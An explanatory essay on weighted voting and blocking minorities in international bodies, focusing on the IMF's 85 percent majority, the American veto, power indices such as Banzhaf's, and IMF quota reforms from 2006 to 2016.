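# Weighted voting and blocking minorities in the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat

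## Weighted votes, blocking minorities and shifting power

Weighted voting gives the members of a body different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what each pays, owns or uses, as with shareholders in a company. Many international organisations instead give every state one vote, which can frustrate the largest contributors. Lipscy recounts in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that the United States, which was the largest contributor to UNESCO's budget and was often outvoted there, asked in the 1980s for rules that would require the support of major contributors. The request failed, and the United States left UNESCO for nearly twenty years.

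A few bodies that handle a lot of money weight their members' votes from the start. They also tend to require a special majority for the most important decisions, which means more than half of all votes, such as 70, 75 or 85 percent. The higher the threshold, the smaller the group that can block a decision. Members' relative wealth and power change over time, so a voting share (a member's percentage of all votes) that looked fair at the founding may look odd forty years later. The IMF, the World Bank and the satellite organisation Intelsat have all had to deal with this problem, and recently proposed AI projects shared among several states would face it too.

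### The three bodies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) dates from the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944. It monitors members' economic policies, gives them technical help, and lends to countries that have trouble paying for necessary imports or servicing their debts (Congressional Research Service, *The International Monetary Fund*, 2022). Its main source of money is the quota, a sum it assigns to each of its 191 members. A member's quota sets its compulsory contribution, guides how much it may borrow, and, together with the basic votes that every member gets equally, determines its total votes (IMF, *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, 2026). Under an amendment printed in the Irish Statute Book, basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all votes, or about 0.03 percent per member. The remaining votes are allocated according to quota.

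The World Bank's main lending arm is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which has 189 members and lends to middle-income countries and some creditworthy poorer ones. It lends money that it borrows on the capital markets, and members back this borrowing by subscribing to shares. The Congressional Research Service, in *The World Bank* (2025), puts the IBRD's capital at $327 billion, of which members have paid in only $23 billion. The remaining $304 billion consists of guarantees on which the Bank has never drawn. Each share carries one vote, so a large shareholder's votes come mostly from capital it has guaranteed but not paid in. Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012), basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total.

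Intelsat owned and ran a global system of communications satellites that carried telephone calls, telegraph traffic and television between countries. It began in 1964 under interim arrangements, and a permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), came into force in February 1973. Each state either took part itself or named a telecommunications company or agency to do so. Members supplied the capital according to their investment shares and received repayment and compensation for its use. The treaty tied each member's investment share to its percentage of all use of the satellites, with a minimum for members that used them little or not at all. The investment share also set a member's votes, so these could change as its share of satellite use changed.

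### How a minority blocks

Suppose a decision needs at least a fraction *q* of all votes. If opponents hold a fraction *b*, supporters can have at most 1 − *b*, so the decision fails whenever 1 − *b* is less than *q*. Any group holding more than 1 − *q* of the votes can therefore stop the decision. This is the blocking condition, and a group that meets it is a blocking minority. A single member that meets it alone has a blocking share, commonly called a veto.

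Take a body with four members, in which A holds 40 percent of the votes, B 30, C 20 and D 10.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | more than 50 percent | nobody |
| 67 percent | more than 33 percent | A |
| 85 percent | more than 15 percent | A, B and C |

(Where a body requires strictly more than half the votes to pass, exactly half is enough to block. That makes no difference to who can block alone here.)

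In the last row, where the threshold is 85 percent, C can block a decision just as surely as A can, with half the votes. D's 10 percent never changes a result, because nothing passes without A, B and C, and those three already have 90 percent together. At 67 percent, D's vote could matter: if B objected, A and C had only 60 percent and needed D to reach 70. Raising the threshold thus helped C and made D irrelevant. High thresholds can protect small members, as their defenders often argue, but only those that can block a decision alone or find partners to block it with them.

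The effect of a voting threshold also depends on whether it is measured against votes cast or total voting power. Ordinary business at the IBRD needs a majority of the votes cast, so a member that stays away isn't counted. The IMF's special majorities are fractions of the total voting power, including that of absent members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The United States is the only member that can block a vote alone at the 85 percent threshold, which both the IMF and the IBRD use for some of their largest decisions. It held 16.53 percent of IMF votes in April 2017, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), and 16.07 percent of IBRD votes in the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2025, both slightly above the 15 percent a member must exceed to block.

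With this kind of veto, C can block a decision that needs 85 percent of the votes but cannot pass one without both A and B. The veto's value depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If the body must approve each loan, deadlock means no loans. If the members are voting on whether to change an existing arrangement, deadlock leaves it in place, which may be what the blocking member wants.

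### The commitment problem

The study of war offers the most useful explanation of why a member would care so much about stopping future decisions when it could negotiate over each one as it comes up. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that fighting harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to a fight. They may fail to reach it because each hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. They may also fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal but the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it.

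For example, suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's benefits at nine tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 now and 0.7 from next year on. The winner would take everything, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 1.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. A permanent split of 60 percent for the declining state and 40 percent for the rising state would be worth 6 and 4, more than either can expect from war now. But next year the rising state will be able to demand 80 percent. The declining state will accept, because 20 percent a year forever is worth 2, the same as it could then expect from fighting (0.3 × 10 − 1). Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's benefit, peace is therefore worth only 1 plus nine tenths of 2, or 2.8,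 to the declining state. It can expect 5 from fighting now, so it fights, although both states would have been better off with the permanent split.

Fearon's general condition for this outcome is δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's benefits. Here the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01. Neither state in the model is mistaken or unusually greedy. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase, and does not expect an attack.

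Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same logic covers much more than this one case. Write *M*₁ and *M*₂ for what the rising and the declining side can each secure on its own, and *V* for the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *V* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

In words, the condition is that the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that agreement would create. In the example, the gain is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 and the surplus is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2. The damage comes from a shift that is both large and rapid. Powell finds this pattern in models of coups, civil wars and policy insulation, in which politicians in office entrench a policy in the bureaucracy so that their opponents cannot easily undo it later. Policy insulation is the most relevant case here because it closely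 resembles writing a veto into a treaty.

Applying an argument about war to voting rules is still an analogy. A declining state can refuse to join the IMF, withhold money or refuse to give up votes, but it doesn't invade anyone. Lipscy links war and institutions historically in *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, an interview with Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre. Before the early twentieth century, he says, states that wanted a better place in the world order often had to fight or coerce others for it, whereas much of that contest now takes place inside institutions. Economic weight also usually shifts over decades, which on Powell's condition ought to make peaceful adjustment fairly easy.

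When members bargain over votes, they are bargaining over a source of power, since a member that gives some up today goes into the next negotiation weaker. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon gives as a main reason that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, the two sides make a long series of small concessions and never fight, as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. Bargaining can break down when power jumps at some particular point, as when a concession includes a mountain pass, though Powell adds that the jump has to be fairly large if war always destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. A blocking threshold creates the same kind of jump. Under an 85 percent rule, a member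 that slips from 20 percent of the votes to 16 loses little, but if it then slips to 14, it loses its veto.

### Two uses of a veto

The familiar use of a high voting threshold is to protect weaker members from a dominant one. If one member holds 60 percent of the votes and a simple majority decides, that member can decide alone. If the threshold is 67 percent, it needs support from some of the others, who hold 40 percent between them and can block it by voting together. A treaty can also protect members regardless of their size. The IMF's original Articles, reproduced in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four fifths of all votes for any change in quotas and also the consent of the member whose quota was to change, so even the smallest member could refuse a change to its own quota.

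A veto can also protect a declining member from a rising one, which partly solves the commitment problem. The rising member cannot credibly promise to show restraint in twenty years, but it can sign a treaty today that will prevent it from acting alone then. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its future strength, because doing so removes the other side's reason to fight now, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. Granting a veto is a smaller concession of the same kind. Without one, a strong founder that expects to decline might not contribute any money.

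The wording of the rule doesn't show which kind of member it is meant to protect. An 85 percent threshold protects whoever holds more than 15 percent of the votes, whether that is a vulnerable member or the most powerful one in the body.

### A veto over the voting shares

The four members in the earlier example now have 100 votes in total, of which D has 10. D has been growing fast and offers to contribute more in return for more votes. If every member received the same percentage increase, nobody's share would change, so D wants a realignment, which is a change in the relative shares. This means dilution for the rest, whose voting shares fall because another member has received new votes.

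If D gets 33 new votes, C has 20 out of 133, or 15.04 percent, and can still block decisions alone under an 85 percent rule. If D gets 34, C has 20 out of 134, or 14.93 percent, and loses its veto. But if issuing new votes also requires 85 percent, C can use its current 20 percent share to block the thirty-fourth vote, or all of them, for as long as it likes. A member can therefore prevent its own dilution if its veto also covers changes to the voting shares.

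The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), as they now stand, require 85 percent of the total voting power for any change in quotas. The Board of Governors, on which every member sits, must review quotas at least every five years, but it has to propose an adjustment only if it thinks one appropriate. In a working paper, Vestergaard and Wade point to a similar gap at the World Bank. People at the Bank have repeated since 1944 that shareholdings and votes should reflect each country's weight in the world economy, but its Articles do not include that principle. Members may all agree that shares should follow economic weight and still have no procedure to ensure that they do.

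It is harder to say how much of the resulting rigidity comes from the veto. Lipscy shows that the IMF voting shares of Germany, Italy and Japan lagged behind their shares of world output for more than half a century after their defeat in the Second World War. This is good evidence that founding shares tend to persist, but it doesn't establish that a blocking share is the cause. He also finds that Japan, which pressed for more influence from the early 1980s, gained it much faster in the World Bank than in the IMF. He attributes the difference to members' outside options, meaning what they can do if they leave or build a rival body. Many institutions can provide development aid, so a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, but far fewer can manage a global financial crisis. On this view, a veto over voting shares best withstands pressure for change when the other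 members lack alternatives to the institution.

Simply abolishing the veto would bring back the commitment problem, because a founder that expects to decline and be outvoted later has reason to demand better terms at the start or to stay out. Members could instead fix in advance how shares will change, so that none has to consent to its own dilution each time. Intelsat did something like this when it tied shares to measured use, though its members first had to agree on the rule.

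## The IMF's 85 percent majority and the American blocking share

The United States can block IMF decisions that require an 85 percent majority because it holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, one and a half percentage points more than it needs. That margin depends on the American quota, on basic votes, and on how many votes the other members have.

### From quota to voting share

The IMF expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that it creates and allocates to its members. One SDR was worth $1.30 in December 2024. A member gets one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus its basic votes. Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs* puts the American quota at SDR 82.99 billion, which gives the United States about 829,900 votes in addition to its basic votes.

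IMF members had 5,041,052 votes in total on 30 April 2025, according to the voting table published with the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025). Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of these, or about 277,400. The 191 members share them equally, so each gets 1,452. The United States has 831,394 basic and quota votes combined, or 16.49 percent of the total.

There is a shortcut for any member:

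voting share = 0.94498 × quota share + (5.502 percent ÷ number of members)

The United States has 17.42 percent of quotas but 16.49 percent of votes, with 16.46 points coming from its quota and 0.03 from its basic votes. Basic votes therefore reduce the American share by almost a percentage point. The two shares are easy to confuse. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service put American voting power at 17.43 percent, which is about right for the quota share but too high for the voting share. At the other end of the table, all but 25 of Tuvalu's 1,477 votes are basic votes.

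Under the older rule, which the Parliament of Australia reproduces beside the new one, every member had a fixed 250 basic votes. These came to matter much less as quotas grew. Leech (2002) reports in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that basic votes fell from over 14 percent of the total in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999, although many small countries had joined in between. Mexico's basic votes fell from 21.7 percent of its own total in 1946 to 0.96 percent. In 2008 the IMF proposed to increase basic votes and fix their ratio to the total, to give low-income countries more of a voice. With today's quotas and the old 250 basic votes, the United States would have 17.25 percent of the votes.

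A member currently needs more than 756,158 votes, or 15 percent of the total, to block a decision that requires an 85 percent majority. The United States has about 75,000 more than that. If the IMF created roughly half a million new votes, raising the total by only a tenth, and gave them all to other members, the American share would drop to 15 percent and the United States would lose its veto. But new quotas also need an 85 percent majority, so this could not happen without American agreement. A commentary from the Atlantic Council (2022) calls a minimum of 15.01 percent critical for American influence.

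Nothing has eaten into the margin lately. The United States had 831,407 votes in April 2017, 13 more than in April 2025. Its quota did not change in between, and the 13 votes disappeared because more members now share the basic votes. (On certain matters the IMF also adjusts votes for members' use of its money, which these figures leave out.)

### Which decisions need 85 percent

The IMF decides by a simple majority of the votes cast unless its Articles provide otherwise. There are many specific exceptions, and the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists most of those that involve money. An amendment reproduced in an Indonesian presidential regulation, *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012), adds an exception for decisions on the size of the Executive Board, which runs the IMF from day to day.

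| Majority | Counted against | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Votes cast | Loans; most policy decisions |
| 70 percent | All votes | Interest that borrowers pay and creditors receive; interest on SDRs; the method of valuing the SDR; postponing a repayment; suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85 percent | All votes | Any change in quotas; allocating new SDRs; changing the principle of valuing the SDR; selling gold; changing the standard repayment periods; the number of Executive Directors; expelling a member; amending the Articles |

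Decisions that set prices and terms generally need a 70 percent majority, while those on the IMF's constitution, its gold and the creation of reserves need 85 percent. Decisions on the same subject sometimes need different majorities. For example, suspending a member's votes takes 70 percent, while expelling the member takes 85 percent.

Two of these decisions require the agreement of a minimum number of members as well as a share of the votes. Expelling a member takes a majority of the governors, and amending the Articles takes three fifths of the members. Small states have almost no votes, but each counts as much as any other member towards these minimums.

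An ordinary loan needs only a simple majority, so no single member can stop one. The Executive Board, which approves loans, has 25 directors, according to the IMF. Some represent one country, while others represent a group of countries and have to cast all the group's votes together, even if its members disagree. The American director has 16.49 percent of all votes. Adding the six next largest blocs would bring that to 48.2 percent, which is short of half. If every director takes part, the United States therefore needs at least seven others to defeat a loan.

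American opposition to a loan has some effect, since a director with 16 percent of the votes already has about a third of what it takes to defeat one. But the United States has to persuade other members to help it block a loan, whereas it can block a quota increase alone.

### How silence counts against a proposal

Special majorities are measured against all votes, including absent ones, so slow governments can delay a proposal that nobody opposes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* shows how long approval can take, as it lists when members accepted two amendments proposed in 2008.

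One of these amendments raised the basic votes. Croatia and Switzerland accepted it first, on 30 September 2008. The United States, the only member with a veto, accepted on 10 July 2009, when it had 16.74 percent of the votes. The total did not reach 85 percent until more than nineteen months later, on 28 February 2011, when the Czech Republic's 0.38 percent brought it to 85.04. The remaining members could delay the amendment simply by not accepting it. Without the Czech acceptance, the total would have been 84.66 percent, and the amendment would not have entered into force even though 116 members supported it.

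The other amendment widened the IMF's authority to invest, and here the headcount condition caused the final delay. By early February 2011, members with over 85 percent of the votes had accepted it, but an amendment also needed acceptance by 113 members. Gabon, with 0.08 percent of the votes, became the 113th on 16 February. Because the 85 percent requirement had already been met, acceptance by any remaining member would have been enough, whatever its share of the votes.

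The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* explains that, under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act, Congress must approve changes to the Articles before the United States can accept them. In practice, Congress therefore holds the American veto over amendments and can use it by not acting.

### Where the 85 percent rule came from

At first the threshold was lower and the American share much higher. When the British and American governments were planning the IMF in 1943, the Americans proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions. They expected to have a veto, and they got one. Leech puts the original American share at 33 percent, well above the 20 percent a member had to exceed to block a decision.

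John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He thought the American plan might reduce American sovereignty, because a group of smaller countries could use its 80 percent rule against the United States. In May 1943 he told the House of Lords that if too much gold were flowing into the United States and it wanted to change the gold value of the dollar, the gold-producing countries might be able to block the change. Two months later he wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that an 80 percent rule restricts a member that wants change as much as it protects one that fears it.

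The American view prevailed, and the original Articles included the four-fifths rule. But the American share shrank, and by 1999 it was 17.55 percent, too small to block a decision under an 80 percent threshold. The United States still has a veto because the current threshold, in the Articles as Justice Canada publishes them, is 85 percent.

Leech says in a footnote that members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 percent in 1969 so that the United States could keep its veto while paying a smaller share of the contributions. He cites no document for this, and the documents from the time give a more complicated account.

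The 85 percent majority entered the IMF's Articles with the First Amendment of 1969, which created the SDR. Currencies still had fixed values in gold, and an IMF rule protected the gold value of its assets. Under the amendment's text, included in New Zealand's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968*, the IMF could waive this protection when all currencies changed their gold values together, but only with 85 percent of all votes.

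The United States doesn't seem to have asked for the 85 percent majority. Time reported that at the ministers' meeting that negotiated the plan, the American Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, wanted to move quickly to the special drawing right (SDR). France demanded a change in the IMF's constitution that would give the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, a veto. The other European countries strongly supported this, and the United States withdrew its earlier objections.

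The arithmetic fits this account. Raising the threshold from 80 to 85 percent gives a veto to any member or group with more than 15 and up to 20 percent of the votes. A member with more than 20 percent already has a veto, so the change only makes its own proposals easier to block. The United States therefore had a reason to object as long as its share stayed above 20 percent, much the same reason Keynes had given in 1943. France and its partners had a reason to insist on the change if their combined share was between 15 and 20 percent.

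The system moved to 85 percent in stages. In January 1969 the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Posts* (1969) reported that 34 countries with a little over 50 percent of the votes had ratified the SDR amendment, which needed 67 countries with 80 percent. This amendment, the First Amendment, thus entered into force under the older threshold for amendments, which has since risen to 85 percent.

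The rest of the change came with the Second Amendment of 1978, which rewrote the Articles after the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. The present section on quotas dates from that revision, since it has a provision about countries that were members on 31 August 1975. The IMF published a separate pamphlet on the new majorities, *Voting Majorities in the Fund* (1977).

Preserving the American veto is a very plausible motive for the later step. The American share was falling from 33 percent to 17.55 percent, and the United States could have blocked a revision that left it without a veto, provided it still had more than 20 percent when the vote came. The Europeans also stood to gain, as they had in 1969, so the two sides could easily have agreed on 85 percent for different reasons. The rule did preserve the American veto, but it is less certain that the members designed it to do so.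 For the First Amendment, the evidence points more towards a European veto that the United States accepted reluctantly.

### Two ways to measure voting power

Keynes argued that a high threshold increases a member's power to block decisions but reduces its power to get them passed. Leech's paper tests this numerically, using measures that start from the fact that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Before 1973, for example, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, but because of how many votes the other members had, it could never change a result.

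The *n* members can divide into supporters and opponents of a proposal in 2ⁿ ways. In some of these divisions, the supporters have enough votes to pass the proposal. A member has a "swing" when the proposal passes with its support and would fail without it.

A member's Banzhaf index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members. John Banzhaf published the index in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had invented a version of it in 1946. The members' indices add up to 100 percent, so one can compare them directly with voting shares.

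The Banzhaf index has a weakness that James Coleman pointed out. In a body of *n* members, each member's index is 1/*n* whether proposals need unanimity or any one member can pass them alone, even though the body would pass almost nothing under the first rule and almost everything under the second. Coleman therefore proposed three measures. In their formulas, *W* is the number of divisions in which the proposal passes and *s* is the number of a member's swings.

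- The body's power to act is *W* ÷ 2ⁿ, the fraction of all divisions in which something passes.
- A member's power to prevent action is *s* ÷ *W*. It is the fraction of the successful divisions that the member could turn into failures.
- A member's power to initiate action is *s* ÷ (2ⁿ − *W*), the fraction of the unsuccessful divisions that the member could turn into successes by joining.

In the body from the previous section, A has 40 percent of the votes, B 30, C 20 and D 10. The four members can divide for and against a proposal in 16 ways. If a decision needs 67 percent, it passes in five of these divisions, with the support of A and B; A, B and C; A, B and D; A, C and D; or all four. A has a swing in all five, because nothing can pass without it. B has a swing in three, since A, C and D have enough votes without it. C and D each have one swing, in the division where only B is opposed.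 The swings add up to 10, so the Banzhaf indices are 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent.

The body's power to act is 5/16, or 31 percent. A's power to prevent action is 5/5, which means A has a veto. A's power to initiate action is 5/11, or 45 percent. The same count at other thresholds gives the following results.

| Votes needed | Power to act | A: prevent / initiate | C: prevent / initiate | Banzhaf index of A, B, C, D |
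|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 44% | 71% / 56% | 43% / 33% | 42, 25, 25, 8 |
| 67 percent | 31% | 100% / 45% | 20% / 9% | 50, 30, 10, 10 |
| 85 percent | 13% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% | 33, 33, 33, 0 |

A gets its veto at 67 percent. Raising the threshold to 85 percent gives it no further power to prevent action and reduces its power to initiate action from 45 to 14 percent. C benefits greatly from the 85 percent rule, which gives it the same index as A. In a small body the changes are abrupt, and C is worse off at 67 percent than under a simple majority. The changes are much smoother with nearly two hundred members.

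### Leech's results for the IMF

Leech applied these measures to the IMF's votes in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent and Japan, the next largest member, had 6.30. He calculated the results for the Board of Governors under different majority requirements.

| Votes needed | Power to act | United States: prevent / initiate | Japan: prevent / initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50% | 76% / 76% | 17% / 17% |
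| 60 percent | 22% | 98% / 28% | 41% / 12% |
| 70 percent | 3.2% | 99.99% / 3.3% | 79% / 2.6% |
| 80 percent | 0.05% | 100% / 0.05% | 98% / 0.05% |
| 85 percent | 0.001% | 100% / 0.001% | 99.8% / 0.001% |

Under a simple majority, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes. Its Banzhaf index is 25.4 percent in the Board of Governors and 22.3 percent in the Executive Board. This is because the other votes are spread among many members. When those members divide at random, their votes tend to cancel out, and the large American block decides the outcome in about three cases out of four.

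At 85 percent this advantage disappears. The American index in the Board of Governors falls to 3.573 percent, while Japan, with about a third as many votes, has 3.565 percent. The United States keeps its veto, but many other countries become very hard to do without, and the Board's power to act falls to about 1 in 80,000. Leech also calculated the share of votes the United States would need for its Banzhaf index to equal its 17.55 percent voting share. It would need 14 percent under a simple majority and almost 70 percent under the 85 percent rule.

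He agrees with Keynes that special majorities make the IMF less able to reach decisions and deprive the United States of most of its power to get its own proposals through. He advises the IMF to decide everything by simple majority, and the United States to support this in its own interest. The United States would lose its formal veto, but its power to prevent action would still be 76 percent, compared with 17 percent for Japan.

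The IMF's voting shares have changed since 1999, the American share by about one percentage point. These changes are unlikely to alter the general pattern, because the power to act collapses mainly because of the 85 percent threshold.

### What the indices leave out

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that every division of the members is equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. With many coins, each side usually gets close to half the votes, and 85 percent is very rare. Real governments talk to each other before voting, and whoever drafts a proposal tries to make it acceptable. Both amendments of 2008 reached 85 percent. The 1 in 80,000 figure therefore doesn't predict how often the IMF will reach a decision.

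The same assumption explains Japan's odd score of 99.8 percent. Japan cannot block an 85 percent decision alone. But when governments vote by coin toss, the few proposals that reach 85 percent do so by a very thin margin, so losing almost any sizeable member would defeat them. If most members had already agreed on a proposal, it would have votes to spare, and Japan would have no power to prevent it.

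In a dispute over the European Union's voting rules, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that no power index can explain how members behave if it ignores what they want. Two members that always agree are in effect one larger member, and two that never agree will not form a coalition even if their combined votes would be enough to win. Leech replies that this attacks a straw man, because the indices are meant for designing institutions rather than predicting behaviour, and a constitution has to work for members whose future preferences nobody knows.

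This reply is fair when the question is how to design a voting rule, but less convincing when Leech uses the indices to advise a particular country with known interests. A member that is content with existing arrangements benefits a lot from the power to prevent and has little use for the power to initiate. His calculation also takes the voting shares as given. If the IMF decided everything by simple majority, including quotas, the other members could vote to dilute the United States further, and its 76 percent would shrink with its share. A country that expects to decline has good reason to keep its veto, even if that means fewer of its proposals are adopted today.

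The IMF hardly ever votes, because its Executive Board looks for a consensus and tries to avoid contested votes. Leech argues that formal voting power still matters because the members know how a vote would go, and this knowledge shapes the bargaining that leads to the consensus. He compares this with the influence of large shareholders, who rarely need to vote at a company's annual meeting because the managers already listen to them.

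That seems right, and the veto is probably the clearest example, since nobody is likely to spend years on a quota proposal that the United States has said it will block. But it supports the importance of votes in general more than it supports any particular index. Leech finds that members have more power to prevent action and less power to act as the threshold rises. This pattern doesn't depend on the assumption that members vote by coin toss, because any coalition that can pass a proposal at 85 percent could also pass it at 70, but some that can pass it at 70 would fail at 85. His exact percentages do depend on that assumption, so they deserve much less confidence.

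### Other groups that could block

Keynes worried about groups of countries that could use a high threshold against the United States. One can work out from the votes of 30 April 2025 which groups now have more than the 15 percent they would need. "Enlarged BRICS" here means Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa plus Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

| Member or group | Votes | Voting share | Enough to block at 85 percent? |
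|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% | Yes |
| European Union (27 members) | 1,286,531 | 25.52% | Yes |
| Original five BRICS countries | 713,202 | 14.15% | No |
| Enlarged BRICS (10 countries) | 849,107 | 16.84% | Yes |

None of them can block a 70 percent decision alone, since that takes more than 30 percent of the votes. The European Union comes closest and could block such a decision together with the United Kingdom and Norway.

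Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together have 16.04 percent of the votes, so these five could block an 85 percent majority without the other 22 EU members. Blocking is more complicated in practice on the Executive Board, where EU members do not sit together. Spain shares a director with Mexico, Ireland with Canada, and Poland with Switzerland, and each of these directors has to cast the group's votes as one. This doesn't matter for changes in quotas, because the Board of Governors decides those and each country votes for itself there.

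The original five BRICS countries were much closer to a blocking share, about 43,000 votes short. Indonesia has almost 48,000, so adding it alone would have given them 15.10 percent. All ten members together have slightly more votes than the United States, and they got there without any change in IMF quotas.

The enlarged group has about 93,000 votes more than it needs to block a decision. China, India, Russia and Brazil each have more than that, so if any one of them did not vote with the group, the other nine members could no longer block. Iran, South Africa or any other smaller member could drop out alone without affecting the result. The United States can block without coordinating with other governments.

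A blocking minority of this kind also cannot give its members a larger voting share, which is what rising countries usually want from the IMF. The ten countries could block a quota increase they considered unfair, but the existing shares would then stay as they are. To change them, the ten would need another 68 percent of the total vote from countries outside the group, including the United States.

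## IMF quota reform from 2006 to 2016

IMF members agreed on quota increases in 2006, 2008 and 2010, each time to give fast-growing economies a larger share. The 2010 increases were the largest, but they took effect only in early 2016 because the United States Congress first had to pass a law.

### How a quota changes

Under the IMF's Articles, as Justice Canada publishes them, the Board of Governors holds a general review of quotas at least every five years and can consider a single member's quota at any time if that member asks. After an 85 percent vote to change quotas, each member keeps its old quota until it consents to the new one and pays for it.

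The United States can therefore hold up a change in two ways. The administration casts the American vote in the Board of Governors and can stop an increase for all members by withholding it. The administration also cannot consent to a new American quota unless Congress passes a law, as the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) explains.

If Congress refuses a quota increase, it directly blocks only the American one. Other members can still raise their quotas, which lowers the American share. But Congress also controls the American veto over amendments, so it can hold up a quota increase for every member when the increase depends on an amendment. The increases in the 2008 and 2010 packages both did.

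### The 2008 formula

The Articles do not define the right size of a quota. For that the IMF has a formula, which it uses to inform negotiations and does not apply automatically. The version that the IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) sets out replaced five older formulas:

calculated share = (0.50*Y* + 0.30*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)^0.95

Each variable is a country's percentage of the world total.

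- *Y* is GDP, averaged over three years. It combines GDP at market exchange rates (60 percent) with GDP at purchasing power parity (40 percent), which allows for the lower prices in poorer countries.
- *O* is openness, the yearly sum of a country's current payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- *V* is variability, or how far current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over thirteen years. It stands in for a country's potential need to borrow from the IMF.
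- *R* is official reserves, averaged over twelve months.

The exponent 0.95 is the compression factor, which reduces large shares proportionally more than small ones. The compressed shares no longer add up to 100 percent, so the IMF multiplies them all by the same number to bring the total back to 100 percent.

The following worked example uses figures for the United States from the IMF's *Quota Formula* (2015), based on data up to 2013.

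| Variable | American share of world total | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 20.0% | 0.50 | 10.000 |
| Openness | 12.7% | 0.30 | 3.810 |
| Variability | 13.9% | 0.15 | 2.085 |
| Reserves | 1.3% | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Total | | | 15.960 |

Raising 15.96 to the power of 0.95 gives 13.9, and the final rescaling increases this by about 4.5 percent, to the published calculated share of 14.5 percent.

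If the members had applied the formula in full, the United States would have lost its veto. Its 14.5 percent of the quotas would have come with about 13.7 percent of the votes, since basic votes slightly reduce a large member's voting share. Without compression, it would have had 15.96 percent of the quotas and about 15.1 percent of the votes, just enough to block.

When the Executive Board agreed on the formula, the data ran to 2005 and gave the United States a calculated share of 19.0 percent, compared with an actual quota share of about 17 percent. The United States thus accepted a formula under which it was underrepresented, but some years later the same formula gave it a calculated share well below its actual share. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless calls it underrepresented because it produced 22.4 percent of world GDP in 2013, at market exchange rates.

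The formula was a compromise, and many members disliked parts of it. Purchasing power parity and compression were among the hardest points to settle. The Board adopted both for only 20 years, after which it would review them.

### The increases of 2006 and 2008

At their meeting in Singapore in September 2006, the governors approved quota increases for four members: China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey. The IMF calls increases for selected members "ad hoc". The four increases added about 1.8 percent to total quotas and reduced the American voting share from 17.02 to 16.73 percent. Because the American quota stayed the same, the increases did not need congressional approval.

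The 2008 package included a second round of ad hoc increases, for 54 members, and tripled basic votes. The table shows how quota shares changed over all three reforms. The last column uses figures from the Congressional Research Service, and the others use figures the IMF published in 2008.

| Quota share, percent | Before 2006 | After the 2006 increases | After the 2008 package | After the 2010 package |
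|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.38 | 17.08 | 17.67 | 17.40 |
| Japan | 6.23 | 6.12 | 6.56 | 6.46 |
| United Kingdom | 5.02 | 4.94 | 4.51 | 4.23 |
| China | 2.98 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 6.39 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.27 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.10 |
| India | 1.95 | 1.91 | 2.44 | 2.75 |
| Mexico | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| Korea | 0.76 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| Turkey | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

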